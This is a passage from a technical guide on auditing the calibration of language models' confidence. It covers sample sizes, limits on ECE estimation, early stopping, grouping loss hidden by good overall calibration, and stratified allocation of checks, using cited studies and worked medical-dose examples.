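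Measured correlations can be at least this high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which names language models mention, gave the models 120 prompts 20 times each. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407. The study measured whether a model named someone, which may be more or less correlated than correctness. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, measured correctness. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. Its several thousand questions therefore gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones, and the margin of error on a model's accuracy grew from 1.2 points to 7.5. The benchmark couldn't separate its three leading models, which scored within a point of each other.

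The *DiagnosticIQ* result also shows that claims in different answers can be related. An auditor should look for whatever makes claims fail together, such as a shared source, company or event. The hundred mergers that depended on one court ruling, for example, have an effective sample size of one.

For a calibration audit, ρ should describe the difference between label and confidence, not the labels themselves. Claims in an answer on a hard subject may all be less accurate than usual, but if the system's confidence is lower too, they needn't share a calibration error. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) build a calibration test on these differences and treat the prompt as the unit of sampling. They show that a test that treats several answers to one prompt as independent can reject a calibrated system if those answers share errors.

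*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that substituting the effective sample size into the earlier formulas is only an approximation, and recommends the beta-binomial distribution, in which each answer has its own error rate. The two methods can require very different numbers of claims for a zero-error certificate. With ten claims per answer and ρ = 0.2, the design effect raises the requirement from 299 independent claims to about 840 clustered ones. Under the beta-binomial, about 95% of answers would contain no errors if the overall error rate were 1%, and 56 error-free answers, or 560 claims, would be enough for the certificate.

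### How accurately anyone can estimate ECE

The formulas so far apply to one level of confidence or to an overall average. Estimating ECE is harder when confidence can take any value, because the system may be overconfident at one level and underconfident at the next. Wang derives a limit on how accurate such an estimate can be. With *n* labelled claims drawn at random and an overall error rate of ε, the worst-case error of even the best method shrinks in proportion to

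(*L*ε/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>

where *L* limits how quickly the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. If *L* is 1, the gaps at 90% and 95% confidence can differ by at most five points. If *L* is 2, they can differ by up to ten.

The cube root comes from the trade-off between wide and narrow bins. With *B* bins of equal width, the gap can vary by up to *L*/*B* inside each bin, and random noise adds an error of about √(ε*B*/*n*). The best balance is where these two errors are equal, at *B* = (*L*²*n*/ε)<sup>1/3</sup>. Each error is then (*L*ε/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many claims, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

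Wang calls the result a "verification floor" and advises treating smaller differences between models as ties. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, a model with a 15% error rate and *L* = 1 has a floor of 0.022, or 2.2 points. For a single subject with 250 questions, the floor is 0.084.

These floors are a useful warning, but they are inexact. A rate leaves out constant multipliers, and Wang's argument adds two errors of this size, which would double the floor. The value of *L* is also uncertain. Two of Wang's tables give different estimates of *L* for Qwen3-Next-80B on the same benchmark, one 2.45 and the other 5, the highest value the procedure allows. The proof of the limit also assumes that the system's confidence is concentrated near its accuracy, and it leaves a logarithmic factor unresolved.

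The floor describes the worst case, in which the gap may swing up and down. If a model were overconfident by the same amount on every question, an auditor with all 14,042 answers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.8 points, well below the 2.2-point floor.

Wang sometimes mistakenly compares differences in *accuracy* with floors for *calibration error*, and on that basis reports that three models are completely unranked in 65% of MMLU's subjects. In professional law, Llama-3.1-405B got 72% of 1,534 questions right, against 68% for the other two models. That difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that Llama was better, but Wang classes it as noise because it is smaller than the subject's calibration floor of 17.5 points.

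Detecting miscalibration takes fewer claims than estimating its size. Wang finds that when the gap is as large as the error rate, detection becomes possible at around 1/ε claims. For a system at 99% confidence, this is 100 claims, compared with the 1,125 calculated above. The difference is again a constant factor. In 100 claims, a calibrated system makes no errors 37% of the time and one with 98% accuracy makes none 13% of the time, so 100 claims provide some evidence but not enough for a reliable test.

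Wang's summary of the paper, "better models are harder to audit", is true if the gap to be detected shrinks with the error rate, as in the right-hand column of the table above. If the gap is fixed, auditing a better model takes fewer claims, as Wang's appendix shows. For a gap of one point and *L* = 1, the estimated number of claims falls from 350,000 at a 35% error rate to 10,000 at a 1% error rate.

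The 1/ε threshold also applies only to simple gaps, such as the same overconfidence at every level. Lee and colleagues proved that if the gap can change direction, subject to a fixed *L*, the smallest detectable ECE shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−2/5</sup>, so detecting a gap half as large takes 5.7 times as many claims instead of four times. Hu and colleagues found the same scaling for tests based on binned ECE, but showed that the number of claims needed to test distance from calibration grows only with the inverse square of that distance. An auditor with a small sample may therefore do better with that measure if near-misses at a cutoff don't matter.

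### Choosing which confidence levels to check

An auditor can often check fewer claims by using the stated confidence to choose which ones to check. Suppose only 5% of a system's claims are stated at 90% confidence. An auditor choosing claims at random would need to check about 6,300 to get 316 at that level. If the system's confidence is already on record, the auditor can sample 316 claims directly from that group, then weight the results by each confidence level's share of all claims when calculating any overall figure.

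Wang argues that choosing which levels to check also reduces the estimation error to the order of √(ε/*n*), with no dependence on *L*. Because ECE ignores the direction of each gap, Wang's strategy uses half the checks to find out whether the system is over- or underconfident at each of many levels. The other half go to the levels where the direction is clear, and there the auditor can take an ordinary average.

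However, the proof wrongly assumes that the direction will be unclear only over a narrow range of confidence. The assumption rests on *L*, which limits how quickly the gap can change, but a gap within that limit can stay close to zero over the whole range. In Wang's example, with 10,000 checks, *L* = 2.5 and a 16% error rate, the strategy uses 625 levels and gives each one eight checks in the first phase. By Wang's criterion, a gap of up to 28 points could go unresolved at a level. In the experiments on MMLU, though, the errors fell faster with this strategy for all three models and were below one point with 2,000 checks. These results are a reason to try the strategy, but not to rely on the claimed rate.

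### Guidance from medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a model that predicts, for example, which patients will deteriorate. Their traditional rules of thumb count events, such as a patient deteriorating, instead of patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that these rules require at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate measures such as the calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. If errors are the events, an audit of a system that is right 95% of the time needs 2,000 claims to meet the lower target and 4,000 to meet the higher one. At 99% accuracy, it needs 10,000 and 20,000.

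A small study can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

They nonetheless treat the rules of thumb as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions are spread. *External validation of clinical prediction models* likewise found that even 200 events and 200 non-events can give imprecise results, especially for calibration. Riley and colleagues instead calculate the sample size from the precision the researcher wants. For the covid-19 model, estimating the overall ratio of observed to expected events required 423 patients, while estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide required 949. Narrowing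 that interval to 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients, which they thought hard to justify because the calibration curves would have been only slightly more stable.

The invented audit of 400 claims gave an interval about 0.5 wide for the slope, and narrowing it to 0.3 would take about 1,100 claims. A real language model could need many more, because a slope is hard to estimate when nearly all the confidences are alike. In Wang's data, Llama-3.1-405B gave more than 99% confidence on 77% of MMLU questions.

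These methods give the sample size needed for a chosen precision. Pavlou, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, also calculate the sample size needed to detect a difference from a target value, which suits an audit with a pass mark. In either case, the auditor can run the simulation of a calibrated system with the expected spread of confidences beforehand to see how much the results vary. The plan should also allow for undecided claims. If 12% are undecided, as in the biography audit, the auditor has to draw 360 claims to get 316 verdicts.

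### Stopping early

The tests above don't account for an auditor who saves labeling time by checking the results as they come in and stopping once they seem clear. If an auditor runs a 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first failure, a calibrated system will fail about 14% of the time. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) found a similar effect when comparing forecasters, with false alarms rising from 5% to as much as 15%.

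Stopping an audit when the result looks good is dangerous because small samples are easy to pass. A system that states 90% confidence and is right 85% of the time will pass an exact 5% test 79% of the time on 50 claims, but only about 20% of the time on 316. A vendor who stops at the first pass can therefore get almost any moderately overconfident system through. Extending a sample after a bad result also makes it easier to pass. Suppose an auditor plans to check 299 claims for a zero-error certificate, finds one error, and continues to 473 in the hope of finding no more. A system with a 1% error rate would then get a certificate 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

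The simplest protection is to fix the number of claims in advance. If the auditor needs to be able to stop early, *e-values* work better. They are like the winnings from a bet against the system. Suppose the auditor suspects that claims made at 90% confidence are only 85% accurate. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 after each wrong claim and by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.944 after each correct one. If the system is calibrated, the bet is fair, because the expected multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × (0.85/0.90) = 1. A fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* multiplying the stake by 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every claim and fail the system as soon as it reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

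If the true accuracy is 85%, the stake takes roughly 260 claims on average to reach 20, although an unlucky run can take far longer. This bet detects only overconfidence. To detect underconfidence as well, the auditor has to divide the stake between two bets. The auditor must choose each bet before seeing the label it applies to.

Sources differ on how much power a test loses by allowing early stopping. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* reports that e-values have lower power when comparing forecasts. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) found in simulations that e-values for calibration had power competitive with that of existing tests that don't allow early stopping.

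Forecasts with distant deadlines complicate the method because the auditor has to place new bets before earlier ones are settled. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that multiplying the results together is then no longer safe at every stopping time. The auditor can change the stopping rule or use a more cautious running product, though the cautious product severely reduces the test's power. For merger claims with deadlines months away, an auditor may lose little by fixing the sample in advance and waiting for the claims to resolve.

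## How good overall calibration can hide errors on the claims that matter

An audit with a large sample, correct labels and a well-chosen measure can still miss a dangerous fault. Suppose an AI medical assistant makes 1,000 claims, all at 90% confidence. Of these, 900 are routine, such as what a drug treats, and 837 of them (93%) are correct. The other 100 are drug doses, and only 63 of them are correct. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 claims are correct, which matches the stated 90% confidence.

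By the standard measures, the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Its overconfidence and ECE are both zero, and its Brier score is 0.09, just as it would be if 90% of each kind of claim were correct. Yet a nurse who relies on its doses will encounter 37 errors per 100 dose claims instead of the expected ten. Narrower bins can't reveal the problem because the assistant states the same confidence for both kinds of claim.

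### How the gaps cancel

Let *w* be the share of claims that are critical, *g*<sub>c</sub> the average confidence minus the share correct on those claims, and *g*<sub>r</sub> the same gap on the rest. The overall gap is the weighted average

*w g*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *w*) *g*<sub>r</sub>

If this is zero, then

*g*<sub>c</sub> = −((1 − *w*)/*w*) *g*<sub>r</sub>

In the example, *w* is 0.1, so the multiplier is 9, and 3 points of underconfidence on the routine claims cancel 27 points of overconfidence on the doses. The multiplier grows as the critical claims become rarer. If doses made up 1% of the claims, the multiplier would be 99, and 0.3 points of underconfidence on the rest would cancel almost 30 points of overconfidence on the doses. Detecting a 0.3-point gap in claims stated with 90% confidence would take about 78,000 claims.

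An audit can miss the problem even if the gaps don't cancel. If the routine claims were perfectly calibrated, the doses would make the assistant overconfident by only 2.7 points overall, and an audit of 400 random claims would pass it more often than not. About 40 of those claims would be doses, and about 15 of the doses would be wrong, compared with four for a calibrated system. The auditor would have strong evidence of the fault but would notice it only by counting the doses separately.

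### Weighting claims by the cost of an error

Overconfidence and ECE count every claim equally, but a wrong dose can do far more harm than a wrong date. An auditor can give each claim a weight *k*<sub>i</sub> equal to the cost of getting it wrong and calculate

Σ *k*<sub>i</sub>(*c*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>) / Σ *k*<sub>i</sub>

where *c*<sub>i</sub> is the stated confidence and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one. If a wrong dose costs ten times as much as a routine error, the medical assistant is overconfident by 12.8 points instead of zero. If it costs 50 times as much, the figure is 22.4 points. People will disagree about the right weight, but any weight above 1 makes this assistant overconfident.

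Weighting the errors by severity shows the same thing. At 90% confidence, users should expect 90 routine errors and ten wrong doses, which total 590 if a routine error counts as 1 and a wrong dose as 50. The assistant makes 63 routine errors and 37 wrong doses, which total 1,913. If every error counted as 1, both totals would be 100.

Costs also determine when someone should act on a claim without checking it. If a check costs *C*<sub>r</sub> and acting on a wrong claim costs *C*<sub>e</sub>, skipping the check costs less on average when the chance of an error is below *C*<sub>r</sub>/*C*<sub>e</sub>, so the rule is to skip it when confidence is above 1 − *C*<sub>r</sub>/*C*<sub>e</sub>. Brom proves that, for a calibrated system, no other rule based on confidence alone has a lower expected cost. The rule is safe for doses, however, only if the system is calibrated on doses in particular.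 Suppose a wrong dose costs as much as eight checks. The threshold is then 87.5%, and a nurse following the rule would use every dose unchecked. The nurse would expect errors to cost 0.8 checks per dose, but they would cost 2.96.

Brom measured such costs for Laya, an open-weight model from 2026 that chooses between listed options. When a wrong action cost as much as ten human reviews, applying the threshold to one version's confidences cost 0.99 reviews per request in Portuguese, barely less than the 1 that reviewing everything would have cost. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the confidences with a single number fitted to labelled examples, reduced the cost to 0.79. When a wrong action cost 100 reviews, using even the adjusted confidences cost 1.28 reviews per request, more than reviewing everything.

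Some scores penalize errors more heavily at higher confidence. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) considers users who each act on a claim only if its confidence reaches some threshold *t*. Acting on a correct claim is worth 1, acting on an incorrect one is worth −*t*/(1 − *t*), and ignoring a claim is worth 0, so acting breaks even on average when the chance of being correct is *t*. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a claim at confidence *s* scores *s* if it is correct and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is not. An error at 90% confidence therefore scores −1.4, and one at 99% scores −3.6.

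This score can distinguish between systems with almost the same ECE. On SimpleQA, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 68.1 and 68.8 points, but their average scores were −2.97 and −1.26, because more of Llama's errors were at close to 100% confidence. To find the problem with the medical assistant, though, an auditor has to calculate the score separately for each type of claim. The assistant scores 0.74 on routine claims and 0.05 on doses, but 0.67 overall, the same as it would score if 90% of each type were correct.

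### Grouping loss

The assistant's problem is an example of *grouping loss*, the error that remains when claims with different chances of being correct share one stated confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Sixty percent of them do have cancer, but the rate could be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another.

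They use a split of the Brier score into three parts. Let *q* be a claim's chance of being correct given everything known about it, and let *a* be the average of *q* over all claims with the same stated confidence *c*. The expected Brier score is then the average of

(*c* − *a*)² + (*a* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the calibration error, the second is the grouping loss, and the third is uncertainty that no forecaster with the same information could remove. If we treat 93% and 63% as the true chances, the medical assistant's calibration error is zero, its grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.27² = 0.0081, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.0819, for a total of 0.09.

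Adjusting the confidences can't remove grouping loss. In an October 2026 paper, Dey and colleagues imagine a model that gives every answer 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right. The model confuses minutes with hours, so it gets every conversion between them wrong, and it gets everything else right. The ECE is zero, even though anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every error. If the model had stated 90%, lowering this to 80% would improve its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 is all grouping loss, because the errors are completely predictable from the type of question. No formula that takes only the stated confidence as input can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, since they all have the same confidence.

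Measuring grouping loss is difficult because nobody observes *q*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore divide the claims at each confidence level into regions and compare the regions' accuracies. If claims at 70% confidence fall into two equal regions with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It could be larger, since *q* might also vary within each region.

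A small grouping loss can hide a large error in a minority of claims. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people. They measured the model's confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Over all answers, confidence was close to the share correct, and the estimated minimum grouping loss was only 0.0021. But calibration was good for answers about American and French people and very poor for answers about almost all Indian and Chinese people. Like the Brier score, grouping loss averages over claims without accounting for who uses them or how much harm an error does.

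### Overconfidence on hard questions

Calibration often varies between types of claim because some types are harder than others. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose confidence varied even less with difficulty than people's does.

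The clearest measurement comes from a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, which tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found them overconfident by nine points overall. In LifeEval, the study's lifespan test, models knew only a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and had to guess the person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. At one year, the hardest setting, their average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being close enough. At 20 years they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a 92.0% chance of being close enough.

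An auditor could therefore get almost any overall result by changing the mix of questions. If 32% of the questions were one-year questions and 68% were twenty-year questions, the 24.6 points of overconfidence on the first group would cancel the 11.5 points of underconfidence on the second, and the models would look calibrated on average.

LifeEval also sets each question's difficulty before the model answers, through the margin it allows. If an auditor instead called questions hard because the system got them wrong, even a perfectly calibrated system would look overconfident on them. The researchers departed from their preregistered plan by scoring guesses with the life-table probabilities instead of marking each one right or wrong, but this is unlikely to have produced the effect.

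For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by an average of 7.3 points in the ordinary chat models and 1.7 points in the reasoning models. Claude 3 Haiku's confidence hardly changed with difficulty, and its overconfidence grew by 10 points. OpenAI's o3, whose average confidence and accuracy were almost identical, still became 1.9 points more overconfident per 10 points of difficulty. If that relation is linear, o3 was underconfident by about 6 points on questions where the best possible guess succeeds 90% of the time, and overconfident by about 9 points where it succeeds 10% of the time.

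Hard claims are sometimes also the ones that matter. The dose of a rarely used drug, for instance, may be both harder to know and more dangerous to get wrong than the dose of aspirin.

### Results for different types of claim

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models for answers and confidences on three sets of questions, using the same method for each. The table shows four of these models, all from 2024 or 2025.

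| Model | Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% correct, ECE 3.3 points | 65%, 24.2 | 18%, 49.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91%, 2.6 | 75%, 7.2 | 12%, 58.5 |
| Grok-3 | 91%, 5.9 | 55%, 26.8 | 33%, 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 91%, 3.5 | 12%, 73.8 | 21%, 70.5 |

The mathematics figures have margins of error of six to eleven points, but the differences between the medical and factual questions are far too large to be due to chance. If 95% of DeepSeek-V3.2's claims resembled the medical questions and 5% resembled the obscure facts, its overall ECE would be at most 5.6 points, despite a gap of 49 points on the obscure facts.

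The topic where errors are most dangerous has the best calibration here, so an auditor shouldn't assume that critical claims are always the worst calibrated. But multiple-choice exam questions are easier than the questions a nurse might ask about an unusual patient, and good calibration on MedQA doesn't show that a model is well calibrated on the nurse's questions.

Newer models' calibration also varies between tests. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues reported results for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and several smaller models. On MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, while several others were strongly overconfident. On 1,000 of the image-based questions in MMMU-Pro, all eight models tested were overconfident on average, by 10.1 points for Sonnet 5 and 59.6 points for the worst model. Choi and colleagues didn't break down either test by subject, so their averages may hide differences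 between subjects.

Brom broke down results by type of request in a test where Laya had to identify which of five options a user was asking for. After temperature scaling, the multilingual version had an ECE of 0.045 over 1,000 requests in Portuguese, but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Brom notes that small groups inflate ECE. Some groups had as few as 30 requests, and if those were spread evenly over 12 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.2. The typical request type's ECE of 0.142 may therefore reflect little more than noise. The 0.312 is harder to attribute to noise, although it is the worst result among many groups. ECE also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether Laya was overconfident or underconfident on dates and times.

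Abbasli and colleagues reported an even larger contrast for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Their claim-level method had an ECE of 0.006 on trivia and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. However, they measured confidence differently in the two tests, using agreement between repeated answers for trivia and the model's own assessment for TruthfulQA. When they applied temperature scaling to the answer's token probabilities in both tests, the ECEs were 0.096 and 0.118. Of the eight methods they tried on GPT-4o, six had a higher ECE on TruthfulQA than on trivia, and two had a lower one.

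They blame the 0.412 on falsehoods that GPT-4o stated confidently, but their other figures don't fit this explanation. When they accepted claims in order from most to least confident, the error rate averaged over all possible stopping points was only 0.2%. This suggests that they had labelled almost all the claims as correct, in which case the method was badly underconfident. The result still shows the risk of relying on a single average, but it isn't good evidence that GPT-4o was overconfident about misconceptions.

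### Forecasts by topic and time

Forecasts are among the claims people are most likely to act on, but there is less evidence about how their calibration varies by topic. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models and two older Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The models saw only the question and couldn't search the web. On questions settled after June 2025, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.129 for 115 weather questions and 0.208 for 243 sports questions. All six models did better on weather than on sports.

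Better Brier scores don't show that the models were better calibrated on weather. If 15% of the weather questions resolved "yes", for example, a forecaster who always said 15% would score 0.1275 without knowing anything about the weather. Li and colleagues separated out the calibration error for Claude Opus, but only for all topics together. It was 0.012, or a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between confidence and observed frequency.

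Some topics had too few questions for firm conclusions. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Sonnet 4.6 may also have seen some of the answers, since its training data ran to January 2026.

Reasoning may improve calibration on some kinds of forecast and worsen it on others. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models' probabilities on prediction markets are too high, and that reasoning versions have a higher ECE. In LifeEval, however, the reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models. The two results involve different models, but they are a reason not to assume that good calibration on one task carries over to another.

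Calibration can also depend on how far off the outcome is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) measured this on two prediction markets, where prices serve as probabilities. Prices were generally too close to 50% when the outcome was far off. Prices on political questions were too close to 50% at nearly all horizons, and a price of 70 cents one week before the outcome corresponded to a chance of about 83%. An auditor could also group an AI system's forecasts by how far off the outcome is, though these market results aren't evidence about AI systems. Li and colleagues did not group forecasts this way, so their results don't show whether the models' forecasts for next week were better calibrated than those for next year.

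### Whether some group always looks bad

A vendor could correctly object that anyone who divides claims into enough groups will find one that looks bad. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system makes 1,000 claims at 90% confidence, and the auditor divides them at random into 20 groups of 50. There is a 39% chance that at least one group will have ten or more errors, which looks like overconfidence of at least 10 percentage points. On average, the worst group will look overconfident by about 8 percentage points.

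The medical assistant made too many errors on doses for chance to explain. If it were calibrated on doses, the probability of 15 or more errors in a sample of 40 would be about 1 in 300,000. Even if the auditor had examined 1,000 groups of that size, the probability of finding such a result by chance would be below 1%.

To account for the number of groups, an auditor can run the simulation used to test ECE, but record the largest gap among the groups in each run. This shows how large the worst group's gap tends to be by chance when a system is calibrated. The method also works when groups overlap, because each simulated claim counts in every group it belongs to.

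If the whole system is overconfident, every group may fail this test without differing from the others. To check whether the groups differ, the auditor can instead shuffle the real labels among claims with the same stated confidence. Shuffling preserves the overall calibration gap but removes any connection between a claim's type and its accuracy. If the real groups differ more than the shuffled ones, the system has grouping loss.

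If an auditor singles out a group of claims only after seeing the labels, they need to check that group again on new claims. The first result probably exaggerates the problem, because the auditor picked the group for looking bad. If the gap was pure luck, it should average zero in the new sample, whereas about 37% of the assistant's dose claims would again be wrong.

### Which group a claim belongs to

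Even when accuracy really does differ between groups of claims, it can be hard to decide which group's accuracy applies to a particular claim, because every claim belongs to many groups. Philosophers call this the *reference-class problem*. A claim about a child's dose of a heart drug is a medical claim, a claim about a dose and a claim about children, and the assistant may be right at a different rate in each group.

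The assistant's 100 doses could hide such differences. Suppose 60 are for adults, with 54 correct, and 40 are for children, with nine correct. The assistant is then perfectly calibrated on adult doses but overconfident by 67.5 percentage points on children's. Suppose also that 50 of the 100 doses cite a source, and 45 of those are correct. A nurse deciding how far to trust a child's dose that cites a source then has two different accuracy figures, 22.5% for children's doses and 90% for doses with a source.

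Neither figure gives the accuracy for children's doses that cite a source. If there are ten such doses, at least five must be correct, because only five doses with a source are wrong, and at most nine can be correct, because only nine children's doses are correct. Their accuracy is therefore between 50% and 90%. The auditor could check those ten directly, but if they were a random sample and seven were correct, the 95% interval for the true accuracy would run from 35% to 93%.

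The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't settle this case, because the children's doses and the doses with a source overlap, but neither group contains the other. Dividing further doesn't help either, because a group of one claim is either 0% or 100% correct, so every confidence between those values would look wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that guarantees for individual cases are impossible in general, and that researchers have turned to subgroup guarantees as a compromise.

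The overall result is no more objective than the result for a smaller group of claims, because "all claims from this assistant" is also a choice of group, and nobody acts on all of those claims at once. Dawid's theorem applies to "every claim that gives a dose" just as much as to all the claims together.

Two requirements rule out most arbitrary groups. First, a user must be able to identify the group before knowing whether the claim is correct, which excludes "claims that were later withdrawn". Second, the group must matter to a decision, either because its errors are unusually harmful or because users would check those claims if they knew the accuracy was low, which excludes "claims with an odd number of words". Questions about converting minutes to hours meet both requirements, but an auditor might not think to list them, so researchers have also developed multicalibration and other methods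 of searching for unknown groups.

These requirements don't determine a single correct group for each claim, because different people make different decisions. A hospital pharmacist who handles all the doses should expect about 37 errors per 100. A nurse on the children's ward should expect about 78 per 100, and needs an audit that reports children's doses separately.

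## Dividing the claims by type and allocating the checks

A hospital pharmacist and a nurse on the children's ward need accuracy figures for different groups of claims, and an audit can supply both only if the auditor plans for them. The usual method is *stratification*, in which the auditor sorts every claim in the population into one of several types, or strata, then samples and reports each type separately. Like the rest of the audit plan, the sorting has to be done before any claims are labeled. Stratification lets the auditor give extra checks to rare types, whose errors can cancel out in the overall figure.

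### Choosing the types

The most practical way to divide the claims is by kind. Anyone can tell a forecast from a statistic by reading it, and different kinds of claims need different checking methods. Calibration also varies with the task. Michael and colleagues found that models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was true, but nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

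Dividing claims by subject is useful because readers know which subject they asked about, but overconfidence and underconfidence within a subject can cancel out. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) looked at Qwen3-8B's computer-security answers with adjusted confidence scores of 70–80%. The average confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model had weighed several plausible answers in its written reasoning, compared with 90.6% of the rest. These percentages imply groups of only 34 and 53 answers, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate the problem, so it probably exaggerates the typical contrast.

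If people use the system in several languages, the auditor should also divide the claims by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of eight model families in over 100 languages, found that LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English. Aya, which was built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them.

Auditors have a strong reason to divide claims by difficulty, since overconfidence tends to grow with it, but difficulty is hard to define. Michael and colleagues point out that tasks people find hard can be easy for a model, and vice versa. It is safer to divide claims by something visible in them, such as how precise a figure they give or how many steps of calculation they need.

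The auditor can use the seriousness of different errors to judge where a calibration gap would do the most harm, but not where one is likely. Users can judge better than the auditor which errors are serious, so the auditor should ask them before writing the plan.

Stated confidence is already recorded for every claim, so grouping claims by it requires no extra data. This grouping also makes the estimate of overall accuracy more precise if more confident claims are correct more often, even when the confidence is badly miscalibrated. But it puts a wrong dose and a correct date in the same group if the system states 90% for both.

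Using all these divisions at once, with four kinds of claim, five subjects, three levels of difficulty, two levels of cost and three of confidence, would make 360 cells, so 1,200 checks would give each cell about three. Detecting that claims stated at 85% confidence are right only 75% of the time takes about 113 checks, so 1,200 checks can support separate verdicts on about ten types. The auditor should therefore choose one main division and report the others as overlapping groups, giving one figure for all medical claims and another for all forecasts, but not a separate one for medical forecasts of moderate difficulty.

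A model can sort the claims by type if it sees only the claims, not their labels. Its mistakes can make the differences between types look smaller. Suppose 1,000 claims that something doesn't exist have 85% average confidence and are right 68% of the time, a gap of 17 points. If the model mistakenly puts 200 simple factual claims with 88% average confidence and 92% accuracy in this group, the measured gap falls to 13.5 points. Two people should therefore sort a few hundred claims by hand to see how often the model gets the type wrong.

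### Three ways to allocate the checks

Suppose the auditor can make *B* checks and has divided the claims into *K* types. Type *j* makes up a share π<sub>j</sub> of all claims and has accuracy θ<sub>j</sub>. The labels in that type have a standard deviation *S*<sub>j</sub> = √(θ<sub>j</sub>(1 − θ<sub>j</sub>)), which is 0.5 at 50% accuracy, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%.

| Allocation | Checks for type *j* |
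|---|---|
| Proportional | *B*π<sub>j</sub> |
| Equal | *B*/*K* |
| Neyman | *B*π<sub>j</sub>*S*<sub>j</sub> / Σπ<sub>k</sub>*S*<sub>k</sub> |

Whichever rule the auditor uses, the overall estimate has to weight each type by its share of the population, not by its share of the checks:

θ̂ = Σ π<sub>j</sub>θ̂<sub>j</sub>

Here θ̂<sub>j</sub> is the share correct among the checked claims of type *j*. If the auditor draws *n*<sub>j</sub> claims at random from each type, the variance of the overall estimate is Σ π<sub>j</sub>²*S*<sub>j</sub>²/*n*<sub>j</sub>. An extra check in type *j* lowers the variance by about π<sub>j</sub>²*S*<sub>j</sub>²/*n*<sub>j</sub>². The auditor can improve the estimate by moving checks to the types where this reduction is largest, until it is equal across types, which happens when *n*<sub>j</sub> is proportional to π<sub>j</sub>*S*<sub>j</sub>. This is called Neyman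 allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

Neyman allocation depends on each type's accuracy, which nobody knows before the audit. Choi and colleagues approximate it with a pilot of ten checks per type. They add half a correct answer and half an incorrect one to each type's pilot results, so a type with ten correct out of ten counts as 95% accurate. Without this adjustment, that type's estimated standard deviation would be zero and the formula would assign it no more checks.

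The pilot results also need separate treatment in the final estimate. If a type does well in the pilot by luck, it gets fewer checks afterwards, so the lucky results would carry too much weight in a simple average of all its checks. Choi and colleagues therefore use the pilot labels only for the pilot claims and estimate the rest of the type from the later checks.

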